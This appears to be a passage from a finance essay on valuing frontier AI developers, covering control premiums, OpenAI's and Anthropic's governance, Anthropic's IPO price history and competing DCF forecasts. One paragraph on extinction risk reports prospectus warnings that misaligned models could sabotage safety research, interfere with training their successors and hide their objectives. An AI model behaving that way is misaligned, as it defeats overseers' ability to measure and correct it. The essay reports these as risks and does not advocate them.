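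Tiny probabilities can still arise when one person asks whether their own action matters. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* builds a mugging from realistic guesses about the minute chance that everyday actions affect humanity's future. Suppose a safety policy would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%, and one shareholder's vote has a one in a billion chance of deciding whether a company adopts it. On average the vote saves 0.4 of a life, but it will almost certainly change nothing. The shareholders as a group don't face this problem, because together they decide the outcome.

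The usual comparison is to wearing a seatbelt, which is very unlikely to save someone's life on any one trip. The forum post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* argues that wearing one isn't fanatical, but that this doesn't justify arbitrary sacrifices for a one in a million chance of a very large payoff. The distinction seems right, because wearing a belt requires almost no sacrifice and people make thousands of trips, so the lifetime chance of needing one is not tiny.

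A one in a million chance of owning most of the future is a Pascalian reason to buy a share. Its value depends on what the future is worth. With a 10% discount rate and 5% growth, all future world output is worth $2,000 trillion, so a one in a million chance of collecting every dollar is worth $2 billion. That is about 0.1% of Anthropic's opening valuation, so on those assumptions an investor can ignore the philosophical dispute over whether such chances should count in full.

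If growth is 9.99%, however, the same formula values world output at $1 million trillion, and the one in a million chance is worth $1 trillion. This long shot accounts for two-thirds of the opening valuation. When such a remote scenario makes up most of a price, an analyst should first check the growth and discount rates. If the figure holds up, whether to buy depends on the investor's attitude to long shots, and more data about the company won't settle that question.

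### Why the market price stays finite

A price can stay finite just because buyers run out of money, so the absence of infinite prices in real markets doesn't show that investors have found an answer. Suppose a company issues a million shares in a gamble like the St. Petersburg game. A thousand fanatics with $1 million each would pay anything for them, and everyone else would pay $10 a share. If the fanatics can't borrow, they can spend a total of $1 billion, so the price is at most $1,000 a share. If their wealth doubles, so does the price they can pay, even though the gamble is the same.

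The seller's resources also limit the payoff, as Peter's did in the coin game. A government could print the money to pay any prize, but the philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued in 1983 that the resulting inflation would make the largest prizes worth much less. A company's shareholders face a similar limit, because their dividends can buy only what the economy produces.

Because of these limits, a fanatic and a cautious investor can trade in the same market, and neither can bid an infinite amount. The limits don't show which investor is reasoning well. They also don't help a regulator or a charity that counts lives instead of dollars, because no buyer's budget limits how many lives a decision might affect.

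## What is control of a frontier AI developer worth?

Whoever controls a frontier AI developer decides which risks it takes, for its shareholders and for everyone else. Buyers often pay extra for control of ordinary companies, so analysts have standard methods for valuing control by how much money it can bring its holder. These methods work less well when someone wants control of a company in order to restrain it.

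### Premiums in takeovers

The simplest method is to look at what buyers have paid before. If a company's shares trade at $100 and a bidder offers $130 a share, the premium is 30%. An analyst can average such premiums over many takeovers and apply the average to another company. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value when it listed, a 30% premium would make control worth $450 billion.

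American takeover premiums averaged between 20% and 30% in the 1980s and 1990s, but Damodaran argues that control can't always be worth that much. Bidders also pay for synergy, the extra profit from combining two companies, and sometimes they pay too much, so control alone must be worth less than the average premium. The average can also perpetuate itself, because a bidder who pays a 25% premium only because others did adds another 25% premium to the data.

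Takeover targets are also unusual companies. In one study that Damodaran cites, the targets of hostile takeovers had earned about 2 percentage points less on their equity than the rest of their industry, and insiders held only 6.5% of their shares. Such companies are often easy to improve and easy to buy, unlike a fast-growing AI developer run by its founders.

Damodaran's alternative, which the first section used for Blockbuster, starts from the company itself:

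value of control in the share price = chance that control changes × (value if run better − value as run)

Suppose an AI developer is worth $1.5 trillion as its managers run it now and would be worth $1.65 trillion if someone ran it for profit alone. A 10% chance of that change adds 0.10 × $150 billion, or $15 billion, to the value of the shares.

On the same numbers, the shares should trade at $1.515 trillion in total. A buyer who is sure of making the change gains at most $135 billion, so the premium should be no more than 8.9%. If investors already thought the change 60% likely, the market price would include most of the gain, and the highest sensible premium would be 3.8%.

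However, the $150 billion is hard to estimate. With a discount rate of 8% and growth of 5% forever, a company worth $1.5 trillion needs a cash flow of $45 billion next year. If running it for profit raised its growth rate to 5.27%, it would be worth $1.65 trillion. The whole value of control could therefore depend on about a quarter of a percentage point of growth, and nobody can forecast growth that precisely.

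### What controlling owners keep for themselves

All shareholders benefit if a new owner runs the company better. But a controlling owner can also get benefits that other shareholders don't, which economists call private benefits of control. For example, the owner might have the company overpay slightly for supplies from another business they own, or use information from the company to invest elsewhere.

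These benefits are hard to observe. Dyck and Zingales (2002) point out in *Private Benefits of Control* that if other shareholders could prove in court how much the owner was taking, they could stop it. Researchers therefore infer the benefits from prices, in two ways.

One way to estimate the value of control is to look at sales of controlling blocks of shares. Suppose a buyer pays $130 a share for 40% of a company, and the remaining shares trade at $110 after the announcement. The $110 includes any improvement investors expect under the new owner, so the extra $20 reflects benefits that only the controlling shareholder will get. That premium is 18% of the market price on 40% of the shares, or about 7% of the value of the company's equity.

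Dyck and Zingales (2004), in *Private benefits of control*, applied this method to 393 sales in 39 countries between 1990 and 2000. The average value of control was 14% of a company's equity, but the national averages ranged from −4% in Japan to 65% in Brazil. The value can be negative because the owner has to keep a lot of money in one company, and may lose their reputation or face lawsuits if it fails.

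Private benefits were smaller in countries with strong legal protection for small shareholders, as well as in those where more people read newspapers or companies paid their taxes. Newspaper circulation and tax compliance were the best predictors when Dyck and Zingales compared all these factors together. Tax compliance may matter because tax inspectors and small shareholders both want to know where a company's income went. But it is hard to tell which factors matter, because the data cover only 39 countries and the factors tend to go together.

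The other method compares shares that have the same claim on profits but different voting rights. If voting shares trade at $105 and non-voting ones at $100, the vote is worth $5. Ordinary investors don't get the private benefits of control, but they might be able to sell their votes at a high price in a fight for control. In the United States, the gap is very small on average but widens sharply when control is contested.

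Estimates from share classes and from block sales are usually similar, according to Dyck and Zingales, but they can differ a lot for a single country. Tatiana Nenova's study of share classes in 18 countries put the value of control at 23% of equity in both Brazil and Australia, while block sales gave 65% for Brazil and 2% for Australia. Dyck and Zingales attribute the differences to the kinds of companies that issue two classes of shares.

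Applied to a developer worth $1.5 trillion, these figures give wildly different values for control:

| Measure | Value of control |
|---|---|
| Takeover premium of 30% | $450 billion |
| Average private benefit in block sales (14%) | $210 billion |
| Lowest and highest national averages (−4% and 65%) | −$60 billion to $975 billion |
| Gain from running the company for profit, if change is certain | $150 billion |
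| The same gain with a 10% chance of change | $15 billion |

The figures differ partly because they measure different things. The $15 billion is what the chance of new management adds for all shareholders, while the $210 billion is what a controlling owner might get for themselves. None of them measures the value of deciding whether a powerful AI system is released.

### Paying for the power to stop

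Suppose a foundation wants to buy the developer in order to delay a system it considers dangerous. The delay would reduce the developer's value from $1.5 trillion to $1.45 trillion, so control is worth minus $50 billion to this buyer by Damodaran's method.

The foundation may still consider that cheap. If the delay lowers the chance of human extinction by 1 in 100,000, it is worth about $75 billion at the lower, worldwide value of life from the section on losses to non-shareholders. But the benefit goes to 8.2 billion people, and the foundation can't charge them for it. Bids for control will therefore tend to reflect what a buyer can earn from it and omit most of its value to everyone else.

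Economic theorists often count the "psychic" value of being in charge among the private benefits of control. Dyck and Zingales doubt that "the pure pleasure of command" could justify premiums of many millions of dollars, which is reasonable for most companies. But a person who believes that the wrong owner of a frontier AI developer could endanger humanity, or who wants to shape a technology that will change everyone's life, might pay much more. A competitor might also pay to slow down a rival.

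Past sales don't measure how strong such motives are. Researchers can measure a premium only when a sale takes place, so owners who would refuse any realistic offer never enter the data. If control exists to protect a mission, one would expect its owners to refuse.

Such a right can have a market price in one sense, because someone may offer to buy it. An offer also shows what the holder gives up by refusing. A charity that turns down $100 billion should be able to explain why keeping control does more good than the grants it could make with the money.

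The argument against selling is that a charity's directors must use its assets for its stated purpose, so they aren't free to simply take the highest bid. If a charity that distributes malaria nets owns a chocolate factory, it can sell the factory and buy more nets. But if a charity's purpose is to make sure that advanced AI benefits humanity, control of an AI developer may be its best means of doing that. Who buys that control then matters as much as the price, because the highest bidder may be the one who plans to take the most risk.

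The second argument is stronger when money can't buy a good substitute for control. For example, a charity can't gain the power to stop a release by funding safety research from outside. But if the charity has already decided to give up control, a bid is still useful evidence of the least it should accept in return. OpenAI faced this question in 2025.

### The bid for OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later raised money through a company that the nonprofit controlled. It capped investors' returns and assigned all profits above the caps to the nonprofit. In December 2024 it proposed a new structure in which the nonprofit would hold shares but no longer have control.

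The nonprofit would have needed fair compensation, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, were reviewing the plan. In January 2025 a lawyer for Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who had since started the rival developer xAI, asked them to let outside bidders compete for the nonprofit's assets. Those assets were hard to value because the claim to profits above the caps would pay off only if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable. The claim was worth little in most futures and perhaps trillions of dollars in a few, so any estimate depended on the probability and size of those rare payoffs.

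On 10 February, a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, including its control of OpenAI. The board unanimously rejected the bid four days later and said OpenAI was not for sale. Musk's lawyers had told a court he would withdraw the offer if OpenAI halted the conversion. The bid may therefore have been partly an attempt to make the conversion more expensive for a competitor, so it is weak evidence of what control was worth to anyone else.

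Musk was also suing OpenAI over the conversion. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block it while the case continued. In May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. In October it completed a recapitalization, which reorganized who owns what.

The commercial business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the company. Under a memorandum with California's attorney general, the Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company. The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

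At OpenAI's valuation of $500 billion that October, the stake was worth about $130 billion, so the Foundation ended up with more than Musk had offered and also kept control. But most of the apparent gain from refusing came from the rise in OpenAI's valuation, which had more than tripled in a year. At the $157 billion valuation that investors had paid in October 2024, the same 26% would have been worth only $41 billion, less than half of Musk's bid.

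The Foundation also received a warrant entitling it to additional shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which requires growth of about 16.6% a year. The warrant replaces some of the nonprofit's old claim on extreme profits, and its value is similarly hard to estimate.

The legal right to appoint directors may be worth less than it appears. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Altman was back four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than safety concerns, but the episode shows how hard it can be for a board to use its powers. If a decision to stop a release has only a one in three chance of holding, the right to make it is worth about a third of what it would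 be if the decision were certain to hold.

OpenAI's current rules have not yet faced such a test in public. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, but warned that many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board and may be "dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. Altman or someone he designates still ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

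### Who controls Anthropic?

Anthropic has divided control among several groups so that no one can buy it on the stock market. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, describes five classes of shares:

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | Yes | One per share, 49.9% of the general vote in total |
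| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires a vote |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters only |

According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and shareholders with a general vote elect the other three. The Trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company and whose job is to help keep it to its public purpose. Trustees choose their own successors. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, but their shares have no general vote.

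The founders can use their majority only if most of them agree. Otherwise, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, their Class F share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days. Issuing more Class A shares doesn't reduce its 50.1% of the vote.

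The Trust's power is also limited. It has no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so it influences the company mainly by choosing directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust, but expects the Trust to run the company once enough founders have left.

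It is less clear who would decide whether to withhold a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a law program on AI at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus to leave that decision to the board.

A hostile buyer could acquire every Class A share and still have only 49.9% of the general vote and no say over the Trust's four directors. The probability of change in Damodaran's formula is therefore close to zero while the structure lasts. It is slightly above zero because founders can leave and the Trust could appoint different directors, but there is no reason to expect those directors to run Anthropic for profit alone.

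### Should outside shareholders pay less?

Outside shareholders might want a discount because their votes can't change anything, or because the people in control might use their power in ways that reduce profits. An analyst should handle these concerns separately.

The lack of useful votes justifies only a small discount. In the example, removing the 10% chance of a takeover lowers the developer's value by 1%, from $1.515 trillion to $1.5 trillion. Research on ordinary companies also suggests a small effect. Damodaran cites a 1988 study in which share prices fell 2.33% when companies announced defenses against future takeovers, and two earlier studies that found no significant effect from similar measures.

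Anthropic's share sale is consistent with votes being worth very little. Anthropic (2026) sold about 313 million Class N shares to seven technology companies at $83 each, the same price that public investors paid for Class A. This test is imperfect because Class N shares generally become Class A when their owner sells them to an outsider, and because several of the buyers also do business with Anthropic. A Class A vote also can't outweigh the founders' share, so even a perfect test would measure only the value of a minority vote.

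Returns on other technology companies don't support a large discount either. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. In the three years after listing, those with more than one class of shares outperformed similar stocks by about 19 percentage points, while those with a single class lagged by 2.4 points. Founders with the best companies may be the most able to insist on keeping control, so this doesn't show that weak voting rights are good for investors. The high returns could also mean that investors demanded too large a discount at the start.

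How the founders and the Trust will use their power matters more. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's duty to balance profit against its public purpose could lead some investors to discount the stock. Whether they should depends on whether their forecasts already include the cost of that duty. An analyst who forecasts cash flows for a company run purely for profit and gets $1.65 trillion would deduct 9.1% for the $150 billion cost of the mission. An analyst who forecasts cash flows under the present managers and gets $1.5 trillion has already included that cost, so deducting another 9.1% would count it twice.

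Investors can show the cost more clearly by putting it in the forecast as a scenario. If an investor sees a 20% chance that Anthropic will withhold a major product, and expects this to cost 30% of the company's value, the expected loss is 6%, or $90 billion. Other investors can then argue about those two numbers. They may well choose lower ones, since Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and expects to lose to rivals if it fails to use AI to build better AI.

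Caution can also make shareholders richer. Suppose releasing a model would add $50 billion to the value of a $1.5 trillion company, but carries a 5% chance of an accident that bankrupts it. The expected loss from an accident is $75 billion, so shareholders gain $25 billion on average if the people in control hold the model back. A manager who ran the company for short-term profit might release it.

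Outside shareholders can therefore justify a separate discount of perhaps zero to 2% for their lack of power, while everything else belongs in the cash flow forecast. None of the evidence supports a 20% or 30% discount based on the premiums bidders pay in takeovers.

These figures assume that the founders won't use control to enrich themselves or make expensive mistakes. Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, which gives the seven of them roughly 9% of the company. A decision that cost Anthropic $150 billion would cost them about $14 billion. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their stake, after which their loss would be about $2.8 billion. Having less at stake makes it easier for them to give up profits for safety, but it also means that other shareholders would bear nearly all the cost of a bad decision. An investor who loses confidence in the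 founders can't vote them out, only sell the shares.

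## What have valuations of frontier AI developers assumed?

Anthropic's shareholders can sell at a public price, but that price has changed a lot in its first few weeks. Anthropic had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share but charged $83, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). This valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in a private funding round in May. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares to the public for $93.5 billion.

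Anthropic's shares first traded at $111.50 on 19 November and fell to about $97 within half an hour, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). They fell another 8.5% the next day, which Almazora's *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO* (2026) describes as part of a wider retreat from AI shares. The shares hit a low the following week and then rebounded, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). The latest prices are from the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻, whose *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026) reports that the shares touched a record $124.17 on 4 December but were down to $114.44 seventeen minutes after the market opened.

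| Date | Share price | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November (offer price) | $83.00 | $1.5 trillion |
| 19 November (close) | $97.17 | $1.76 trillion |
| Low in the week of 23 November | $73.85 | $1.33 trillion |
| 30 November (close) | $106.45 | $1.92 trillion |
| 3 December (close) | about $121 | $2.19 trillion |
| 4 December (9:47 a.m.) | $114.44 | $2.07 trillion |

The right-hand column scales up the "fully diluted" figure of $1.5 trillion, which includes shares that employees and others may still receive. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a lower value at the same first-day share price, probably because it counts only existing shares.

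Anthropic's value rose by about $850 billion between the November low and the close on 3 December. That is roughly OpenAI's entire valuation in March 2026, which was $852 billion according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding* (2026).

### A short financial history

Analysts had little data. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, note that Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $197 million to about $16.9 billion in seven quarters. A long-term forecast has to extrapolate from those few quarters.

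Anthropic's profits are even harder to interpret. In the first half of 2026 the company lost $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion. But Damodaran (2026) points out in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* that $72 billion of the loss was a non-cash charge on a convertible bond, which leaves an operating loss of a little over $8 billion. In the third quarter the operating loss was $567 million, or 3% of revenue, according to the research company Sacra. Anthropic's preferred measure, which excludes stock paid to employees and some charitable contributions, shows a profit of 15% of revenue for the same quarter.

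Computing power is Anthropic's largest cost, at $9.9 billion in the third quarter. Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, uses the updated prospectus to put the company's computing commitments at about $900.9 billion, of which about $451.6 billion falls due by the end of 2030. That averages about $106 billion a year, compared with a current rate of about $39 billion. To keep earning $1.72 for every dollar it spends on computing, as it did in the third quarter, Anthropic would need revenue of over $180 billion a year.

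### Competing forecasts

Damodaran published his valuation two days after the prospectus appeared and expected to be called "hopelessly wrong by both bulls and bears". He compared the task to using a gifted kindergartner's report card to decide how much to put in the child's college fund. His inputs appear in a Chinese report, 金融界's *幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026).

New Constructs, a firm that sells stock research, used a reverse DCF, which starts from a price and works back to the profits that would justify it. *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’* (Dina, 2026) describes the results, which New Constructs published before the prospectus, when Anthropic was reportedly aiming for a $2 trillion valuation. The investor Chan Ahn, whom Webull quotes, also asked what a $2 trillion valuation would require and got a very different answer.

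| Forecast | Value today | Revenue | Profit margin | Other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damodaran | $1.48 trillion | about $1 trillion in 2036 | 27.5% before tax | 9.74% discount rate; $1 of investment for each $3 of added sales |
| New Constructs, lowest case | $144 billion | about $445 billion in 2035 | 20% after tax, reached over ten years | 20% yearly growth from 2028 |
| New Constructs, reported target | $2 trillion | $3.6 trillion in 2035 | 10% after tax from the start | 56% yearly growth from 2028 |
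| Ahn, reported target | $2 trillion | $725 billion in 2036 | 25% of revenue left as cash | 10% discount rate; final value of 25 times yearly cash flow |

New Constructs also has a middle case of $1.1 trillion with 36% growth. If the first two years match the other cases, revenue reaches about $1.2 trillion in 2035.

All of these forecasts are optimistic by the standards of ordinary companies. To reach $1 trillion in ten years, Anthropic would have to grow by about 31% a year from its third-quarter rate. Even in New Constructs' lowest case, Anthropic would earn $89 billion after tax in 2035, about what Meta made in the past year. New Constructs nevertheless doubts that Anthropic has "a viable business", because it expects free open-source models to hold down the prices Anthropic can charge.

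### Which input matters most?

A simplified version of Damodaran's valuation shows how much each input matters. Revenue of $1 trillion at a 27.5% margin gives a profit of $275 billion, or about $206 billion after tax at 25%. For Anthropic to be worth $1.48 trillion today at a 9.74% discount rate, it has to be worth about $3.75 trillion in 2036, which is 18 times that after-tax profit. This assumes that the cash Anthropic takes in before 2036 roughly equals what it spends. The table changes one input at a time.

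| Input | Range | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2036 | $200 billion to $1.5 trillion | $0.3 trillion to $2.2 trillion |
| Margin after tax | 10% to 25% | $0.7 trillion to $1.8 trillion |
| Value in 2036 as a multiple of profit | 10 to 25 | $0.8 trillion to $2.0 trillion |
| Discount rate | 13% to 9.74% | $1.1 trillion to $1.5 trillion |

The revenue range runs from Damodaran's worst case to his best. The margins are the lowest and highest in the forecasts above. A multiple of 10 means that profits stop growing after 2036, and 25 is Ahn's figure. Revenue changes the value more than sevenfold. Every other input changes it less than threefold, and the discount rate changes it least.

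The $0.3 trillion at the low end is probably too high. If revenue were only $200 billion in 2036, Anthropic would struggle to pay for the computing power it has already ordered, and a 27.5% margin would be unlikely. The inputs in the two tables don't include a probability that the company fails outright, although Damodaran mentions that its debt is rated BB+, just below investment grade.

The tenfold gap between Damodaran's $1.48 trillion and New Constructs' $144 billion comes much more from the multiple of future profit than from revenue. Damodaran assumes 2.2 times as much revenue and nearly the same after-tax margin, which leaves a factor of more than four. Damodaran values the company at about seven times its 2036 profit, while New Constructs' lowest case values it at only 1.6 times its 2035 profit.

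The most likely reason is the losses in the earlier years. Dina reports that New Constructs put Anthropic's 2025 operating margin at minus 175% and, in the lowest case, assumed margins would improve over ten years. In the $2 trillion case, where the company is profitable from the start, the value is 5.6 times the 2035 profit. The operating loss had shrunk to 3% of revenue by the third quarter of 2026, so a lowest case with years of large losses looks too pessimistic about losses, though New Constructs may still prove right about competition.

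The first year of a forecast also matters a lot, because every later year builds on it. Cape Fear Advisors calculated the ten-year return on buying Anthropic for $2 trillion, assuming revenue later grows as fast as Alphabet's did in its best decade from a similar size. If the third-quarter slowdown continues, next year's revenue is about $82 billion and the buyer earns 2.2% to 4.5% a year, less than on a government bond. If revenue instead grows at the slowest of eight rates they measured from the prospectus, it reaches $193 billion and the buyer earns 11.4% to 13.9% a year. It will be clear by late 2027 which revenue figure was closer.

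### Pricing by comparison

Investors often skip the long-term forecast and look at what the market pays for similar companies. Damodaran calls this pricing, as opposed to valuing, and predicted that it would determine what buyers paid for both Anthropic and OpenAI.

The investor Tunguz, in *Anthropic grew from $1B to $30B in 15 months*, compared companies by their value as a multiple of the next year's expected revenue. Anthropic was valued at 17 times that revenue, the network company Cloudflare at 23 times and the data company Palantir at 49 times. Anthropic was expected to grow by 165%, compared with 29% for Cloudflare and 62% for Palantir.

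Those multiples value Anthropic at $850 billion, $1.15 trillion or $2.45 trillion, using Tunguz's estimate of $50 billion in revenue. The highest valuation is almost three times the lowest, and neither of the other two companies is a close match. Tunguz thinks a discount makes sense partly because AI developers need so much capital, and because nobody knows whether Anthropic's margins will end up like a software company's or a utility's.

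A multiple also implies a long-term forecast, since investors pay 49 times revenue only if they expect revenue and profits to rise for years. An analyst who applies the multiple to Anthropic adopts that forecast without seeing it. If the market is too optimistic about AI in general, the valuation of Anthropic will contain the same error. It will also include whatever allowance investors make for extinction, because that allowance is already in the other companies' prices.

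### Is a forecast of this kind worth anything?

Ludovic Phalippou, a finance professor at Oxford, thinks we learn almost nothing from these valuations. He writes that some people get $1 trillion and others $1.5 trillion, probably depending on whether they assume perpetual growth of 3% or 3.5%. His own valuation is "under $1 billion", and he says he has no discounted cash flow model to support it.

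The remark about growth is unfair. At Damodaran's discount rate, raising perpetual growth from 3% to 3.5% increases the terminal value by about 8%. The increase would be 50% only at a discount rate of 4.5%, which nobody uses for a company like this. The figure of under $1 billion can't be a literal price for the whole company, since Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash.

Phalippou's main objection is more serious. He asks what evidence allows anyone "to attach meaningful probabilities to these outcomes today". Anthropic's main product didn't exist in its current form a few years ago, and the leader in its industry can change within months. In March 2026 the best models of the four leading developers were within 22 points of each other on Arena, a public ranking in which the top score was 1,503. He also doubts that developers will keep the profits from AI, because chip makers, cloud providers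 and electricity suppliers can charge them so much.

To show the scale of the assumptions, Phalippou calculates that at 25 times earnings, a company worth $1.4 trillion needs a yearly profit of $56 billion, which requires $280 billion in revenue at a 20% margin. Anthropic would have to earn this right away. Allowing for a wait strengthens his case, because if investors want 10% a year and receive nothing for ten years, the company must be worth $3.6 trillion by then. That requires a yearly profit of about $145 billion and revenue of about $730 billion.

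The usual reply is that someone has to set a price anyway. Anthropic had to state a price in its prospectus, and investors had to decide whether to buy the shares at $83. An investor who refuses to forecast and doesn't buy has still acted as if the shares were worth less than $83.

Phalippou accepts valuation in private equity, where a buyer starts from a business plan and a target return and calculates the most they can pay. Ahn and Cape Fear Advisors do something close to this for Anthropic. People will be able to check their results against figures such as next year's revenue. But the results show only what has to happen for the price to make sense, and Phalippou is right that they don't show how likely that is. Damodaran's estimate of $1.48 trillion was very close to the offer price of about $1.5 trillion, but this is weak evidence that either was right, because buyers and analysts had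 read the same prospectus and the market price was more than a third higher about two weeks after the offer.

### Extinction and transformation

Anthropic gave investors an unusually long list of risks in its prospectus. In September, before the prospectus was public, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the company's lawyers would word the risk of ending civilization. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned, warning that AI developers were "gambling with our lives".

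According to Nolan, the risk factors take up about 94 pages, and in them Anthropic acknowledges that people inside the company share the worry about existential risk. It warns that AI systems could take harmful actions at scale without human intervention. Its models write much of its code and do a growing part of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work or interfere with the training of its successors. Anthropic adds that models have become better at hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment may decline.

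American securities law requires companies to describe such risks but not to estimate their probability, so analysts can't take a probability from this chapter for their valuations. The inputs reported for Damodaran, New Constructs and Ahn don't include a probability of extinction. The risks that 金融界 lists from Damodaran's analysis are business risks, such as cyclical spending by customers, the computing commitments and changes in regulation.

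All the forecasts also describe a very successful company in an economy that otherwise carries on as usual. If world output grows by 5% a year from about $120 trillion, $1 trillion in 2036 would be about 0.5% of it. Even Damodaran's best case is under 1%.

Leaving out extinction risk makes the estimates too high. If an investor believes humanity has a 10% chance of dying out before 2036, and market discount rates don't yet include that risk, the $1.48 trillion estimate falls to $1.33 trillion. With a 25% chance, it falls to $1.11 trillion. If the risk is instead 1% a year and never ends, the estimate is about $1.13 trillion, because the risk keeps reducing expected payments after 2036. Each of these reductions is smaller than the effect of halving the revenue forecast. Extinction risk also lowers the value of other companies' shares, so the adjustment matters less to someone choosing between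 Anthropic and an index fund than to someone choosing between saving and spending.

Leaving out a transformative outcome pushes the estimate the other way. *The Average of Zero and Infinity is* (The Blind Squirrel, 2026), from a pseudonymous investment newsletter, quotes a line popular among venture capitalists, that the average of zero and infinity is infinity. It answers that an investor who believes this needs to buy only one share, and replaces infinity with a deliberately extravagant $120 trillion, about a year of world output.

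A 1% chance that Anthropic is worth $120 trillion in 2036 would add about $0.47 trillion to Damodaran's figure at his discount rate, more than a 25% chance of extinction would take away. But the $0.47 trillion depends on a dollar being as useful in that future as in any other. If AI also made everyone ten times richer, so that each dollar was worth a tenth as much to them, the same 1% chance would add only about $0.05 trillion.

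So $1.48 trillion is better read as Anthropic's value if AI becomes one of the largest industries in history and the world otherwise stays recognizable. An investor who cares about the extremes can't treat it as an average over everything that might happen.

### A donation with a profit cap

In the operating agreement of its commercial arm, OpenAI used to advise investors to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation". It warned that they might lose everything and that it was "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world", meaning a world with artificial general intelligence. The first warning is common for startups, but the second describes a future in which even a huge payout may be worth little to the person who receives it.

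*Anthropic's $30 trillion fantasy* (Marcus, 2026) mentions reports that Anthropic sometimes asked job candidates whether they could accept the company's stock going to zero.

OpenAI also capped investors' returns when it set up its commercial arm in 2019. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their money, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. OpenAI said it expected lower caps for later rounds.

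Such a cap can remove most of the average return even though hardly any investments reach it. On the venture capital curve from earlier, only about one investment in 380 returns more than 100 times its cost, but capping returns at 100 times cost lowers the average from 7.35 times the money invested to about 2.1. If that curve applied to OpenAI, its first investors gave up more than two-thirds of their expected gains to the nonprofit.

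In May 2025, OpenAI announced it would replace the caps with ordinary shares, and it did so in its October recapitalization. Altman argued that the caps had made sense when one developer seemed likely to dominate, but not with many strong competitors. If he is right, the extreme payoffs are less likely than they once looked, and removing the caps was worth less to investors than the curve suggests.

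Investors in 2019 bought a claim with capped returns, while the $852 billion valuation of March 2026 is for shares with uncapped returns. Some of the increase in price comes from profits that used to belong to the nonprofit, so comparing the two prices overstates how much investors' expectations for the business itself rose.

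## How can a stake be priced when the tails cannot be measured?

OpenAI's $852 billion valuation came from a private funding round. Such valuations are usually calculated by multiplying the price of the newest shares by the total number of shares. In most startups, though, the newest shares are worth more than the others because they come with better terms.

### Working back from the last round

Venture investors usually buy preferred shares. If the company is sold, they can either take their money back before anyone else is paid or convert to common shares and take their percentage of the proceeds. Founders and employees mostly hold common shares.

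Suppose investors pay $100 million for preferred shares that convert into 20% of a company. The headline valuation is $500 million. If the company later sells for $80 million, the investors take all of it. If it sells for $300 million, they take $100 million and the common shareholders get $200 million. They convert only if the price is above $500 million, because 20% of it is then more than the $100 million they would otherwise get.

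These payoffs are combinations of options. Write C(K) for the value today of a right to buy the whole company for K million dollars at the time of the sale, and V for the value of the company today. Then

common shares = C(100) − 0.2 × C(500)

preferred shares = V − C(100) + 0.2 × C(500)

Nobody knows V, but the investors have just paid $100 million for the preferred shares, so an analyst can solve for the V that makes the second line equal 100. Valuers call this a backsolve. BDO's *Demystifying Valuation Methodologies* describes the method as based on the Black–Scholes option formula. With a sale in five years, volatility of 80% and a riskless rate of 4%, V is about $372 million, which makes the headline figure 34% too high for the company as a whole and 47% too high for the common shares.

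Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, built a valuation model for companies with several share classes. They applied it to 135 American unicorns (private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion), using the terms of each share class from legal filings. Reported valuations averaged 48% above fair value, and 14 of the companies were overvalued by more than 100%.

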